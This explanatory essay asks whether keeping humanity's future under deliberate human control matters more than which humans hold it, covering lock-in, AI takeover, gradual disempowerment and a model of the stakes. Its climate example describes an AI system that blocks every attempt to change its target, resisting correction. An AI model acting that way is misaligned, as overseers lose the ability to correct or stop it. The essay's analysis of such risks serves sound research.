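# Whether keeping the future under deliberate human control matters more than which humans control it

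## The question and the three futures it compares

The priority claim holds that keeping humanity's long-term future under deliberate human control matters more than which humans exercise that control. Humans have deliberate control when they can compare possible futures, choose among them, carry out their choice and revise it later. People who accept the claim worry most about a world in which no human can do these things, for instance because an AI system runs it and nobody can stop the system. Critics answer that control by the wrong people could be as bad as that world, or worse.

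The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early argument for the claim in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). People occasionally asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote a powerful AI. He replied that the outcome would be the same as if well-meaning university researchers wrote it, because neither group would know how to make such a machine do what its makers wanted. Until someone solves that technical problem, he wrote, the makers' "intentions will be irrelevant to the outcome".

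This argument holds only while the technical problem is unsolved. Once someone solves it, the makers' wishes matter a great deal. Yudkowsky accepts this, and warns that a project can get everything else right and still fail at the last step, choosing something good for the machine to do. So the force of the argument depends on how hard the technical problem is, and specialists disagree widely about that. Holden Karnofsky's *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), published on his blog Cold Takes, cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that the problem will drastically spoil the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%, with answers almost everywhere in between.

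The question has become pressing because advanced AI might make one arrangement of power or values permanent. No ruler or constitution has managed that so far, because dictators die, their heirs want different things, officials resist orders and neighbours invade. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can) would make it feasible to preserve a detailed statement of people's values or goals perfectly, far into the future. People could also build institutions out of AGI systems that would, with high probability, pursue those goals competently for millions of years and plausibly trillions. The paper's claim is about what the technology would allow, not whether anyone would use it that way.

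The philosopher William MacAskill, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, thinks that much of the future's course could be settled within the lifetimes of people now alive. His summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists ways this might happen. AGI could enforce the rules of an institution. Power could concentrate worldwide, settlers could spread through space, and people could design new kinds of beings or permanently alter themselves. The list also includes the first immortal beings. If a ruler were immortal, tyranny could no longer end with the ruler's death.

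In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the longer essay behind that summary, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance here measures how widely the possible futures differ in how good they are, and it falls as events rule some of them out. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events in question will occur. He expects most of the fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI systems disempowering humanity. If he is right, much of what this century settles will depend on what people do with their power while they still have it, so the critics of the priority claim are raising a real issue.

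The ordinary restraints on power may also weaken in the same period. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and human levels of ability, and that it isn't clear they will work against someone who commands a vast and very fast AI workforce.

### Terms

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that "far exceeds the capability of the best humans across all domains", and adds that many of the biggest companies are racing to build it. A chess program on a phone already beats every grandmaster, but this doesn't worry people because the program can only play chess. A superintelligence would outperform the best humans by the same margin in law, engineering, persuasion and war.

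Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A satnav that takes a driver to the street she meant, rather than to another street of the same name, is aligned in this sense, even if she is fleeing a robbery. Because alignment does not require the intention to be good, solving it would not by itself settle who should give the instructions.

A specification is the stated goal, rule or training signal that a powerful system or institution is built to follow. For example, a call-centre manager might want her staff to help people but pay them by the number of calls they finish in an hour. The pay rule is the specification, and staff can satisfy it by hanging up on difficult callers. Misspecification is the gap between such a rule and what its author wanted. In Yudkowsky's much more extreme example, developers train an AI by rewarding it with pictures of smiling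 humans, and it covers the solar system with tiny molecular smiley faces. The call-centre manager can at least notice the problem and change the rule next month.

Lock-in takes that option away. It is a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to change for a very long time. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of a group called Formation Research, sets the scale at centuries, millennia or longer and traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005. The width of railway tracks is a mild example. Once a country's rails and trains all fit one width, the country tends to keep it, even if its engineers would choose another today. A determined government could still replace the rails at great expense, but full lock-in could not be reversed however much people were able to spend.

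A takeover is the seizure of decisive power over the world, by an AI system or by people using one. Takeover and lock-in often go together, but either can happen alone. If the treasurer of a small charity changes the passwords on every account and shuts out the trustees, that is a small-scale version of a takeover, but it isn't lock-in if the trustees get their accounts back within a week. Lock-in can also come from a lawful vote whose result nobody can undo.

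### One technology, three futures

Suppose engineers find a cheap way to cool the planet. Aircraft spray reflective particles high in the atmosphere, less sunlight gets through, and temperatures drop. The spraying also changes where rain falls. Somebody has to decide how much to spray and where, and those decisions affect harvests around the world.

In the first version, many states settle the matter by treaty. Their citizens argue about it, parliaments vote on it, and the delegates agree on a modest amount of cooling with a review every ten years. At the first review, farmers in one region report that their rains have weakened, and after a bad-tempered conference the delegates cut the spraying back. This is broad control, in which many people share the power to choose through institutions they can revise. It doesn't guarantee good decisions. The delegates could ignore a poor country for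 decades or agree unanimously on something foolish, but they could also recognize the mistake and vote again.

In the second version, the head of the agency that built the fleet commands it alone. AI systems fly the aircraft and guard the airfields, so there are no pilots or soldiers who might refuse her orders. She picks the temperature that suits her own country. The rains fail on another continent, and the people there have no vote, no court and no way to reach her. This is narrow control, which one person or a small group holds without the consent of the rest. Yet she can read the reports of failed harvests and give a different order tomorrow. She may never do so, but a human decision still determines what happens.

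In the third version, a committee wants a climate in which people can live and farm. It hands the fleet to an AI system with a written target of holding the Earth's average surface temperature at a certain figure. The members worry that some later government will meddle, so they have the builders make the system block any change to its target. The system holds the average at that figure, but the rains fail across half a continent. Every committee member and every government now wants the target reworded, but the system goes on spraying and blocks each attempt to alter it, since an altered target would make the original one harder to meet. AI researchers call a system corrigible if people can correct, retrain or stop it, and this one is not. The outcome is a loss of human control, in which an AI system sets the course of events and no human can deliberately change it.

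Competition can bring about the same loss without any badly written target. Rival states might each have a fleet and spray more than they would like because none dares to stop first. Karnofsky describes this kind of pressure on a far larger scale, among powers that hold very advanced technology and feel driven to expand as fast as they can for fear of one another. Each government in such a race makes choices every day, but none chose where the race ends up, and none can quit the race on its own.

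People did make choices in the committee's story. The members worded the target, gave the fleet to a machine, and chose the lock. They need not have been a clique; every adult on Earth might have voted for them. If the test of a human future were only that humans chose it at the start, all three versions would pass. They differ in what people can do after the rains fail. The delegates can vote again and the official can change her mind, but in the third version the spraying continues even if everyone alive agrees that the target is wrong. The dispute over the priority claim is therefore about whether people can keep choosing, and only partly about who chose first.

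Yudkowsky made a related complaint in 2004 about people who proposed fixed moral principles for AI. He wrote that they never asked "what if I got the Four Great Moral Principles wrong?" and so provided no emergency exit. He also granted that providing an exit does not make the first choice neutral. Programmers who build a machine to consult all of humanity still decide how it does so, and that decision may shape everything afterwards.

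One version can turn into another. The official might order her machines to keep enforcing her chosen temperature after her death, in which case narrow control would become loss of control when she died. The treaty might permanently forbid amendments and have AI systems enforce the ban. The committee could have avoided the disaster with an off switch and a rule about who may use it.

This also raises a difficulty for the priority claim. A farmer whose rains have failed may find the second and third versions hard to tell apart, because he can't influence the official any more than he can influence the machine. The official could still change the policy, which is some comfort, but how much depends on how likely she is to do so and how long she and her successors can keep control of the fleet.

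### A short history of the dispute

In a 2004 paper written at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should first work out what all of humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. He called this the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind. His stated aims included keeping humankind in charge of its own destiny and preventing the programmers from hijacking it.

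In 2021 Karnofsky contrasted a "caution" frame, which emphasizes how carefully people develop transformative AI, with a "competition" frame, which emphasizes who leads its development. He took both seriously and was unsure which mattered more, though he feared that people would overrate competition.

If a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, why should anyone trust other humans with it, given that their values differ too? Joe Carlsmith raised this question in a 2024 essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*.

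Forethought has published much of the later work. Davidson (2025) compared seizures of power by humans and by AI systems in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, and leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad, while acknowledging uncertainty.

In *Better Futures* (August 2025), MacAskill argued that improving the future humanity gets if it survives deserves roughly as much priority as ensuring its survival. He recommended aiming for "viatopia", a condition in which society can steer itself towards very good outcomes without having decided in advance what they are. Forethought published a separate essay on the idea in January 2026.

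The newest contribution questions whether humans should stay in control, which the older ones mostly took for granted. On a Forethought podcast in September 2026, the blogger Matthew Adelstein argued that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future, and that locking in present human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale. He and his host, Fin Moorhouse, also discussed whether humans should keep the power to take those decisions back.

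## What it means for humanity to choose its future deliberately

Deliberate control requires understanding the options, reaching a decision, carrying it out and being able to revise it. A village that builds a flood wall meets all four conditions if the villagers know roughly what the wall will do, vote for it, find the money and the builders, and can knock it down if it sends the water into the next valley. Any one condition can fail while the other three hold, which makes it harder to say whether anyone is in control.

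### Hard cases

A government holds a referendum on the question "Should we protect our farmers from drought?" and a large majority votes yes. The law behind the question gives one company every river in the country, but hardly anyone except the minister who wrote it knows this. Officials carry out the voters' decision, but it was the minister who chose what happened to the rivers, because the voters didn't understand what they were voting on. This is narrow control, even though millions of people took part. It need not last, since farmers who lose access to the water can demand another vote. People can make up for not understanding a decision if they are still able to revise it later.

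People may be unable to understand some options, even when these are presented honestly. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants, as a stand-in for superintelligent AI that serves humans. In one story, the humans get deep satisfaction from spearing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on farms and drop them next to the ant colonies. The ants could not have predicted this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards. In another story, the humans may only do things that ants can recognise. When a fungus breaks out, they steer infected ants away from the colony, but they are not allowed to develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. These ants can follow what their helpers do, but they lose most of the help as a result.

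The comparison assumes an enormous gap in intelligence. Conitzer grants that if AI becomes only somewhat more capable than the best human specialists, people could still contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He sees little reason to expect the gap to stay that small.

A benevolent machine that granted every wish would seem to give everyone plenty of control, but the wishes could add up to something nobody wished for. If a billion people asked for a quiet house by the sea, the coast would fill up and none of the houses would be quiet. People also can't wish for things they have never thought of. The machine could try to get round both problems with something like Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, which means acting on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In Conitzer's last story, humans set up a council to do this for ants. The council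 splits into rival theories, and on its best guess the humans send some ants off at close to the speed of light so that those ants can watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts there is even an answer to what the ants would want, because an ant able to understand the options would have to be a very different creature.

By that stage the guardian is making the decisions, and people's control depends on whether it stops when they wish it to. If it does, they can still change course, even though they never understood what it was doing. If it doesn't, it wasn't granting every wish. Life under such a guardian might still be very pleasant. Whether it would lack anything important is a separate question about the value of choice in itself.

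Delegation is easier to judge. Suppose a town hires an engineer to run its dam. The councillors don't understand the sluices, but they can dismiss her and hire a replacement within a week, so the town has handed over the work and kept control. Now suppose the town votes instead to give her the post for life, with the right to name a successor who will have the same right. The vote might fully meet the other three conditions, but like the climate committee's lock, it leaves nobody able to revise the result.

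Humanity can make some irreversible decisions and still control its future. Parents can't undo having a child, but they haven't lost control of their lives in the sense that matters here, because they can still respond to what happens next. The lifelong appointment is different because it takes away the town's power to respond.

Delegation can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The council keeps its right to dismiss the engineer, but over forty years she automates the sluices, the other engineers in the region retire, and nobody is left who can run the dam by hand. Dismissing her would now flood the valley. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same possibility for whole societies, where people may still hold formal authority that has no effect after permanently losing any realistic way to regain their influence.

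### Whether a group that large can decide

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity as a whole has no central authority and no stated objectives. Its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions interacting through culture, markets and the competition of ideas. The paper therefore defines control at this scale as humanity's collective capacity "to set and reset goals that determine what future it inhabits". This definition assumes that a group can have a goal in the way a person can, which is doubtful even for a small group.

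Suppose a commission of three must decide whether to license a powerful new AI system. All three agree that the system should get a licence if, and only if, it is safe and its benefits will reach everyone. They vote as follows.

| | Is it safe? | Will the benefits reach everyone? | Should it get a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
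| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the commission's answers contradict each other. By majority vote, it concludes that the system is safe, that the benefits will reach everyone, and that the system should not have a licence, although every member agreed that a system meeting both conditions should have one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

A majority can also support a decision while rejecting every ground for it. *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, an essay by the philosopher Philip Pettit, gives the example of three judges who must order a retrial if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, but two of the three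 also reject each ground for it.

More conditions make the problem worse. Suppose the licence depended on three conditions and each member of the commission rejected a different one. Every condition would pass by two votes to one, but all three members would oppose the licence.

Counting the votes differently doesn't remove the difficulty. Pettit and the political theorist Christian List proved in 2002 that if a rule treats all voters alike and all questions alike, and always returns a yes or a no to each question, it will give contradictory answers for some set of voters who are each consistent. A group that wants to be consistent has to treat some questions differently from others. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit describes two options. Members can debate the premises and then vote only on the conclusion, or they can vote on the premises and let the results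 settle the conclusion. In the licence case, voting on the conclusion produces a refusal for which the commission can give no reason that most of its members accept, while voting on the premises produces a licence that has good reasons behind it but that two of the three members oppose.

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit give qualified support to voting on the premises. A group that votes this way can reason consistently, much as a person can, so the dilemma does not show that groups cannot make up their minds. But the method leaves a lot of power with whoever decides which questions count as premises. Members can also vote against their own beliefs to get the outcome they want. Ben thinks the system is safe but doesn't want it licensed. If he votes "no" on safety, the safety condition fails by two votes to one and he gets the refusal he wanted. The commission's record is then consistent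 but no longer reflects what its members think.

List and Pettit's answer works for groups that have a constitution, an agenda and someone to count the votes. Humanity has none of these, although parts of it sometimes build them for a particular purpose. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the best example. Governments signed it in 1987, after scientists had explained what the chemicals were doing, and industry largely stopped making the worst of them. The members must reassess the controls at least every four years and have tightened them repeatedly. Every state in the United Nations has ratified the treaty, so humanity's size doesn't rule out a deliberate global choice. But the treaty covered a small group of products with few manufacturers, and substitutes were already being developed. It would be much harder to agree on what sorts of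 minds should exist in a thousand years, or who should own the other planets.

### How much control there has ever been

For most of history, nobody chose the future for humanity as a whole. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the rise of farming as an example. Farmers could get more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers could, so they had larger populations and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the people they displaced. Assadi thinks that if the whole species could have voted on farming, most people would probably have voted against it.

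He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future isn't necessarily bad, and a compromise that leaves every powerful party a little dissatisfied still counts as chosen.

The AI commentator Matthew Barnett makes a stronger historical argument. Civilisation has never had much central control over its cultural values, he says, so we should not be surprised if that continues with AI. Even if engineers solve alignment, cultural and evolutionary forces could still change values greatly. He is also inclined to oppose deliberate attempts to fix values in place, partly because he fears they would restrict innovation and let institutions decay on a very large scale. If he is right, following the priority claim would mean trying to keep a kind of control that people have never had.

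Competition does not always dictate what societies do. Assadi notes that many countries regulate nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them money. Some constitutions and religions have also lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. But he suspects that this freedom from competition may be temporary. Modern people are far richer than they need to be to survive, so they can afford inefficient choices. Technology also changes too quickly for competition to eliminate the practices that do worst at any given stage. If population growth eventually uses up the spare wealth, or technology stops advancing, competition may again determine which practices survive.

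Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes where that could lead. He supposes that people learn to make uploads, which are computer copies of human minds, and that uploads can buy mental skills from outside suppliers. An upload who is bad at arithmetic rents an arithmetic module, then one for language, and eventually one that makes its personal decisions. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient and lose business to those who outsource. The result may be a rich and technologically advanced economy in which nobody is conscious. In Bostrom's milder version, workers remain conscious, but only those who never stop working survive, and music, jokes and friendship disappear because they bring no economic benefit.

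Evolution gave people music and jokes, which suggests that they are useful. One theory is that they work like a peacock's tail, as a display that proves an individual's quality because it is hard to produce. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but doubts that it would last. Banks already judge customers' wealth more by statements and certificates than by expensive watches, and future minds could hire auditors to inspect each other directly.

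Bostrom thinks people couldn't stop the process by banning the ruthless types of mind from arising, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. The alternative is to change the incentives, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that still enjoy their lives. But a country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could do it, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a machine, a stable alliance or even a self-enforcing moral code. He claims only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out the bleak outcome, not that it is the default. He also warns that building a singleton could raise the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime.

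Assadi allows for more ways to avoid an evolutionary future, in which competition decides what happens. A world government could prevent it, but so could strong cooperation between independent states, or weapons and terrain that favour defence so heavily that a community can safely ignore its rivals. If competition is bound to win when all three are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to a world government, a 50% chance to strong cooperation if there is no world government, and a 30% chance to a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. Her estimate of the chance of an evolutionary future must then be at least 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how confident a person would have to be about at least one of the three to dismiss the danger.

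The historical objection therefore changes what the priority claim requires, because humanity has only a patchy ability to steer its future, not firm control that it could hold on to. That ability has grown in some places, and AI might strengthen or destroy it. Assadi himself thinks that AGI's power to make decisions last could allow humanity to choose its future for the first time.

### How control could fade without a takeover

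Drifting was also safer in the past than it may be in future. Cultures could develop in strange ways, but they had to keep enough people alive and working, because a custom that starved its followers tended to disappear with them. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could remove this constraint, and they describe how people could lose control even if no AI system ever tries to seize it.

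The loss of human control could begin in the economy. An insurance company replaces its claims staff with AI and cuts its prices, and other insurers have to do the same or lose their customers. As this spreads through other industries, most people's work stops being worth a wage. They can no longer threaten to strike, and because they have less to spend, companies give them less attention as customers.

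Culture changes at the same time. AI systems write the songs and the news, and keep people company. Until now, every idea has needed people to pass it on, but this will no longer be true. Ideas can spread because they suit the AI systems that produce and circulate them, whether or not they benefit people.

The state also comes to need its citizens less. A government that collects its taxes from AI companies and relies on automated police and soldiers can ignore a general strike or a mutiny. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration". In his account, it arose because states could not compete without free and educated citizens. He estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100.

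Each of these losses speeds up the others. AI companies with enormous revenues can pay for lobbying and favourable news coverage. Voters who hear all day that automation is inevitable elect politicians who remove the limits on it, which lets the companies grow further. Kulveit and colleagues think this could become effectively irreversible. It can happen without anyone intending it, because the insurer, the voter and the minister may each be making a sensible choice, as the councillors were when they let their engineer automate the dam.

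### Objections

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that accounts of gradual decline, including Kulveit's, bring in society but say too little about how it works, and that many of their gaps result from this. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, gives a more detailed criticism, covering the economy, culture and the state in turn.

On the economy, the post points out that people who lose their wages can still own assets. Shares in AI companies would pay dividends to their human owners, who could have AI invest the money for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between many copies would push those wages down, and governments could tax the rest. Kulveit answered in the comments that shares are only useful if the state enforces property rights, and that taxing AI also depends on the state, so people would be relying on an institution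 that no longer needs them. The critic replied that property already depends entirely on the state, so it isn't clear what would change.

They also disagree about who shapes culture. The critic expects people to stay in charge as long as they have the money, because AI systems will make what people will pay for. The critic also expects people to notice that those who let AI exploit their weaknesses do badly, and to copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit thinks this reverses cause and effect, since culture largely determines what people want to buy. He claims, for example, that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, who have almost no economic power, influence what Elon Musk thinks.

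The critic's hardest question is why the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of the AI companies, would give up their influence, even if ordinary citizens lose theirs. If alignment works, the critic argues, these leaders will have truthful advisers warning them about what is coming, and there are few enough leaders to make a deal. Kulveit replied that large institutions don't really work this way, and that the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, as they did centuries ago, but the king now has little say over the money.

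Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he tried to defy Parliament again. On this reading, the history looks more like an ordinary takeover, in which a few rulers lose by force and the rest give in. The commenter thought Voltaire was a better comparison. French aristocrats read him because he was wittier than anyone on their own side, and some came to agree with him. AI writers might talk people out of power in the same way, although people who wanted to keep it could have AI writers too.

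In the post, the critic grants that AI may concentrate power in few hands, and guesses that every human losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. So the critic expects this process to end in narrow control more often than in loss of control. It would then matter a great deal which humans are in charge.

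The critic also tried to build the strongest case for the other side. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, and AI systems don't seek power but do keep some of what they produce for worthless projects of their own. People prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them, and the leaders are too numerous and trust each other too little to agree to stop. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that diverts more than 99% of the proceeds. The critic found this more convincing than expected, but still unlikely.

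Another of the post's arguments is that giving decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because the AI would be better than they are at getting them what they want. The case of the dam suggests that this is right for as long as people can take the decisions back. The post's argument that most of the work can wait, because a slow process gives people time to notice and respond, is less persuasive. The process also weakens people's ability to respond, so a town that doesn't notice its problem until the fortieth year is too late to fix it.

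### Attempts to model and measure it

Researchers have started to describe the process more precisely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models it as a causal chain in which AI with general abilities displaces human workers, who can then no longer afford what they need to survive. It classifies the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes that governments might not step in because they are occupied with visible emergencies, and the slow loss of people's role in the economy never becomes one. In its scenario, elections still take place thirty years later, but the winners approve whatever the algorithms recommend. Both papers present theoretical models, and neither shows that the process has begun.

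*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how people use language models today for signs of what it calls situational disempowerment. It distinguishes this from simply deferring to a machine. A person who follows her satnav has not lost anything important. The worry is that what people produce with AI might reflect their values less than what they produced alone, and might win in the market anyway because it is cheaper. According to the study, Kulveit and colleagues describe a more permanent and structural version of this problem. That is a large step from individual use, and counting bad conversations would not reveal how much influence citizens have over their government.

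*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a scale for that influence. It scores effective human agency from 0 (no meaningful say) to 1 (a strong say), with a separate figure for the probability that people will lose their say permanently. The paper offers the scale as shorthand, and anyone using it would first have to judge which kinds of influence matter.

Keeping the two figures separate helps in assessing the priority claim. A country under military occupation might score 0.2 today but be very likely to recover, while a comfortable country whose people are forgetting how to run its power stations might score 0.8 but be about to drop to zero permanently. Someone who cares about keeping the future open should worry more about the comfortable country.

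The scale does not measure how influence is divided between people, as the paper acknowledges. A world of eight billion voters and a world with one all-powerful ruler could in principle get the same score. It is easy to say that keeping human control comes before deciding who has it if control is either present or absent. But if control comes in degrees, defenders of that priority have to say how much of it they would give up to share the rest more widely.

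Whether humanity can keep choosing its future depends on whether small losses of influence add up. Suppose people lose 1% of their remaining influence every year. They would have about 90% left after ten years, 37% after a century, and less than 1% after five centuries. A one-time loss of 10% would leave them with 90% indefinitely, but the two cases would be hard to tell apart for the first decade. Barnett, who doubts that perfect alignment is possible, expects humans to lose control gradually, as in the first case, and would accept that to get the benefits of AI sooner. His opponents expect something closer to the one-time loss, because people could use mostly reliable AI to build more reliable AI.

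## What it means for one aim to matter more than the other

A town librarian worries that the building could burn down and that the committee that chooses the books has poor taste. If she says that fire safety matters more than the choice of books, she could mean any of four things. The first is that a fire would do more damage than the committee ever could. The second is that her next £100 would do more good spent on smoke alarms than on books. The third is that the alarms have to go in first, because it makes no sense to fill shelves that may soon burn. The fourth is that no improvement in the books could ever justify the slightest extra risk of fire.

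She can accept some of these versions and reject others. For example, if the building already has sprinklers and stands next to the fire station, she can agree that a fire would be the bigger disaster and still spend the £100 on books. Hardly anyone would accept the last version, because it would mean removing all the paper from the library to make it as safe as possible.

The priority claim is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that more value is at stake in keeping human control than in deciding who has it, that effort put into keeping control does more good, that control has to be secured before deciding who has it, or that keeping control takes priority no matter what must be given up for it.

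### Absolute priority and coming first

Bostrom once argued for something close to absolute priority for a different aim, reducing existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He wrote that this should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who want the greatest total wellbeing and have no special aversion to risk. He later proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids such a catastrophe. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count as a catastrophe, so Maxipok does not put human control ahead of the question of who has it. But an absolute version of the priority claim would work the same way and have the same weakness.

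In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the weakness of giving one aim absolute priority. They imagine that small terrorist groups can make weapons that would kill everyone, and that governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. Forming one would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but authoritarian control and a loss of diversity would make the future permanently 5% worse. If a future without this loss is worth 1, not forming the government is worth 0.99 and forming it is worth 0.95. Under Maxipok, the rule of minimising existential risk, governments should form it anyway. An absolute priority for human control would similarly require people to accept a dictator who made an AI takeover one millionth less likely.

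MacAskill and Assadi reject the idea that every possible future is either excellent or nearly worthless. They point out that an immortal dictator could make society anything from dreadful to wonderful, depending on what the dictator wanted. If there were only those two kinds of future, the strict rule would do no harm, because only the odds between them would matter. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a post on the same subject, objected that critics confuse the strict rule with the rule of thumb, which could be useful even if the strict rule is false. The priority claim could likewise be a decent rule of thumb even if it is not strictly true.

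Something can also come first without mattering more. A surgeon washes her hands before an operation, but the operation matters more. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes an argument of this kind in an online discussion about whether to keep humans in control or to give AI systems better preferences in case they take over. He thinks keeping control achieves more, because "we could always later create AIs with the preferences we desire". He also expects people with an outlook similar to his own to hold substantial power. His argument therefore relies partly on who will be in control, which is the question that was supposed to be settled later. If the official who commands the cooling fleet will never give it up, nobody else will get to decide later who should run it.

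### A model with three values

The following numerical model, which is original to this report, makes claims about stakes easier to examine. Let *b* be the average value of a future under broad control, *n* the average under narrow control, and *m* the average if humans lose control. The best future people could realistically reach scores 1, an empty universe scores 0, and a future worse than an empty universe scores below 0.

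Suppose some work makes loss of control slightly less likely and narrow control more likely by the same amount. The expected value of the future rises by *n* − *m* for each unit of probability moved. Other work might move probability from narrow to broad control, for a gain of *b* − *n* per unit. More is at stake in preventing loss of control if *n* − *m* is larger than *b* − *n*. This is true whenever *n* is above the midpoint of *b* and *m*, meaning that narrow control is closer in value to broad control than to loss of control.

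If *b* is 0.6 and *m* is 0, the midpoint is 0.3.

| Value of narrow control (*n*) | Gain from replacing no control with narrow control | Gain from replacing narrow control with broad control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Someone who expects a dictator to be selfish but otherwise fairly normal, and to want music and friendship to continue, might choose the top row. She should think that more is at stake in keeping human control than in which humans have it. Someone who thinks a good future depends on many people arguing and experimenting might choose the middle row and conclude the opposite. The bottom row is for someone who expects a dictator to be cruel, and who therefore thinks handing control to a few people is worse than humans losing it.

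All three people could agree on everything except *n*, so the dispute about stakes depends heavily on its value, and specialists disagree about that. Davidson leans towards putting *n* below *m*, while a commenter on Davidson's post recalled that people in the field had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better than AI takeover. The value of *m* also matters. If a world run by AI would be worth 0.3, the midpoint rises to 0.45, and the person in the top row changes sides.

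So far the model has assumed that people who avoid losing control always end up under a dictator. They might instead end up with broad control. Call the chance of that *q*. The gain from preventing loss of control is then *qb* + (1 − *q*)*n* − *m*, and it exceeds *b* − *n* if

*n* > ((1 − *q*)*b* + *m*) / (2 − *q*).

With *b* at 0.6 and *m* at 0, raising *q* from 0 to 0.5 lowers the threshold for *n* from 0.3 to 0.2. Someone who puts *n* at 0.25 ranks sharing power first when *q* is 0, by 0.35 to 0.25, but ranks control first when *q* is 0.5, by 0.425 to 0.35.

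The pessimist in the bottom row changes her advice too. With *n* at −0.2, preventing loss of control is worth doing if *q* is above one in four, because the chance of broad control then outweighs the danger of a cruel dictator. But she still won't think more is at stake in preventing loss of control than in sharing power. Even if *q* were 1, the threshold would fall only to *m*, and her *n* is below that. A defender of the priority claim can therefore answer many critics by arguing that human control would probably be shared, but this won't persuade anyone who thinks dictatorship is worse than rule by machines.

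### From stakes to effort

The model measures gains per unit of probability, but people deciding what to work on also need to know how much their work would change that probability. This depends partly on the problem's tractability (how much progress effort brings) and partly on its neglectedness (how few people already work on it). The first few people to work on a problem usually find easier and more valuable things to do than the thousandth.

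The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. In *Extreme power concentration*, it says that only "a few dozen" work on the danger that AI will let a small group make all the important decisions, and that fewer still do so full time.

Suppose the smaller field, which works on power concentration, has 50 people, and that each doubling of either field moves the same amount of probability. One more person then moves twenty times as much probability in the smaller field as in the larger one. In the top row of the table, preventing loss of control has twice as much at stake, but the extra person would still do ten times as much good by working on power concentration. The ranking reverses if doubling the smaller field moves less than a tenth as much probability as doubling the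 larger one. Someone can therefore believe that losing control would be the greater disaster and still have good reason to work on power concentration.

The count of a few dozen may not be the right one. It covers only those concerned with AI in particular, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that judges, journalists, election officials and opposition parties also work against concentrated power. The count is the relevant one if AI would let someone bypass these older institutions, but if they would also stop a dictator who commands AI, many others are already working on the problem.

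Despite the difference in numbers, 80,000 Hours still ranks AI takeover as its top problem. It ranks extreme concentration of power among the most pressing problems, but says so few people have tried to address it that nobody knows yet how tractable it is. Badly executed work could also backfire, for instance by giving ambitious people the idea of seizing power or by starting a scramble for it. 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly.

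### Survival and flourishing

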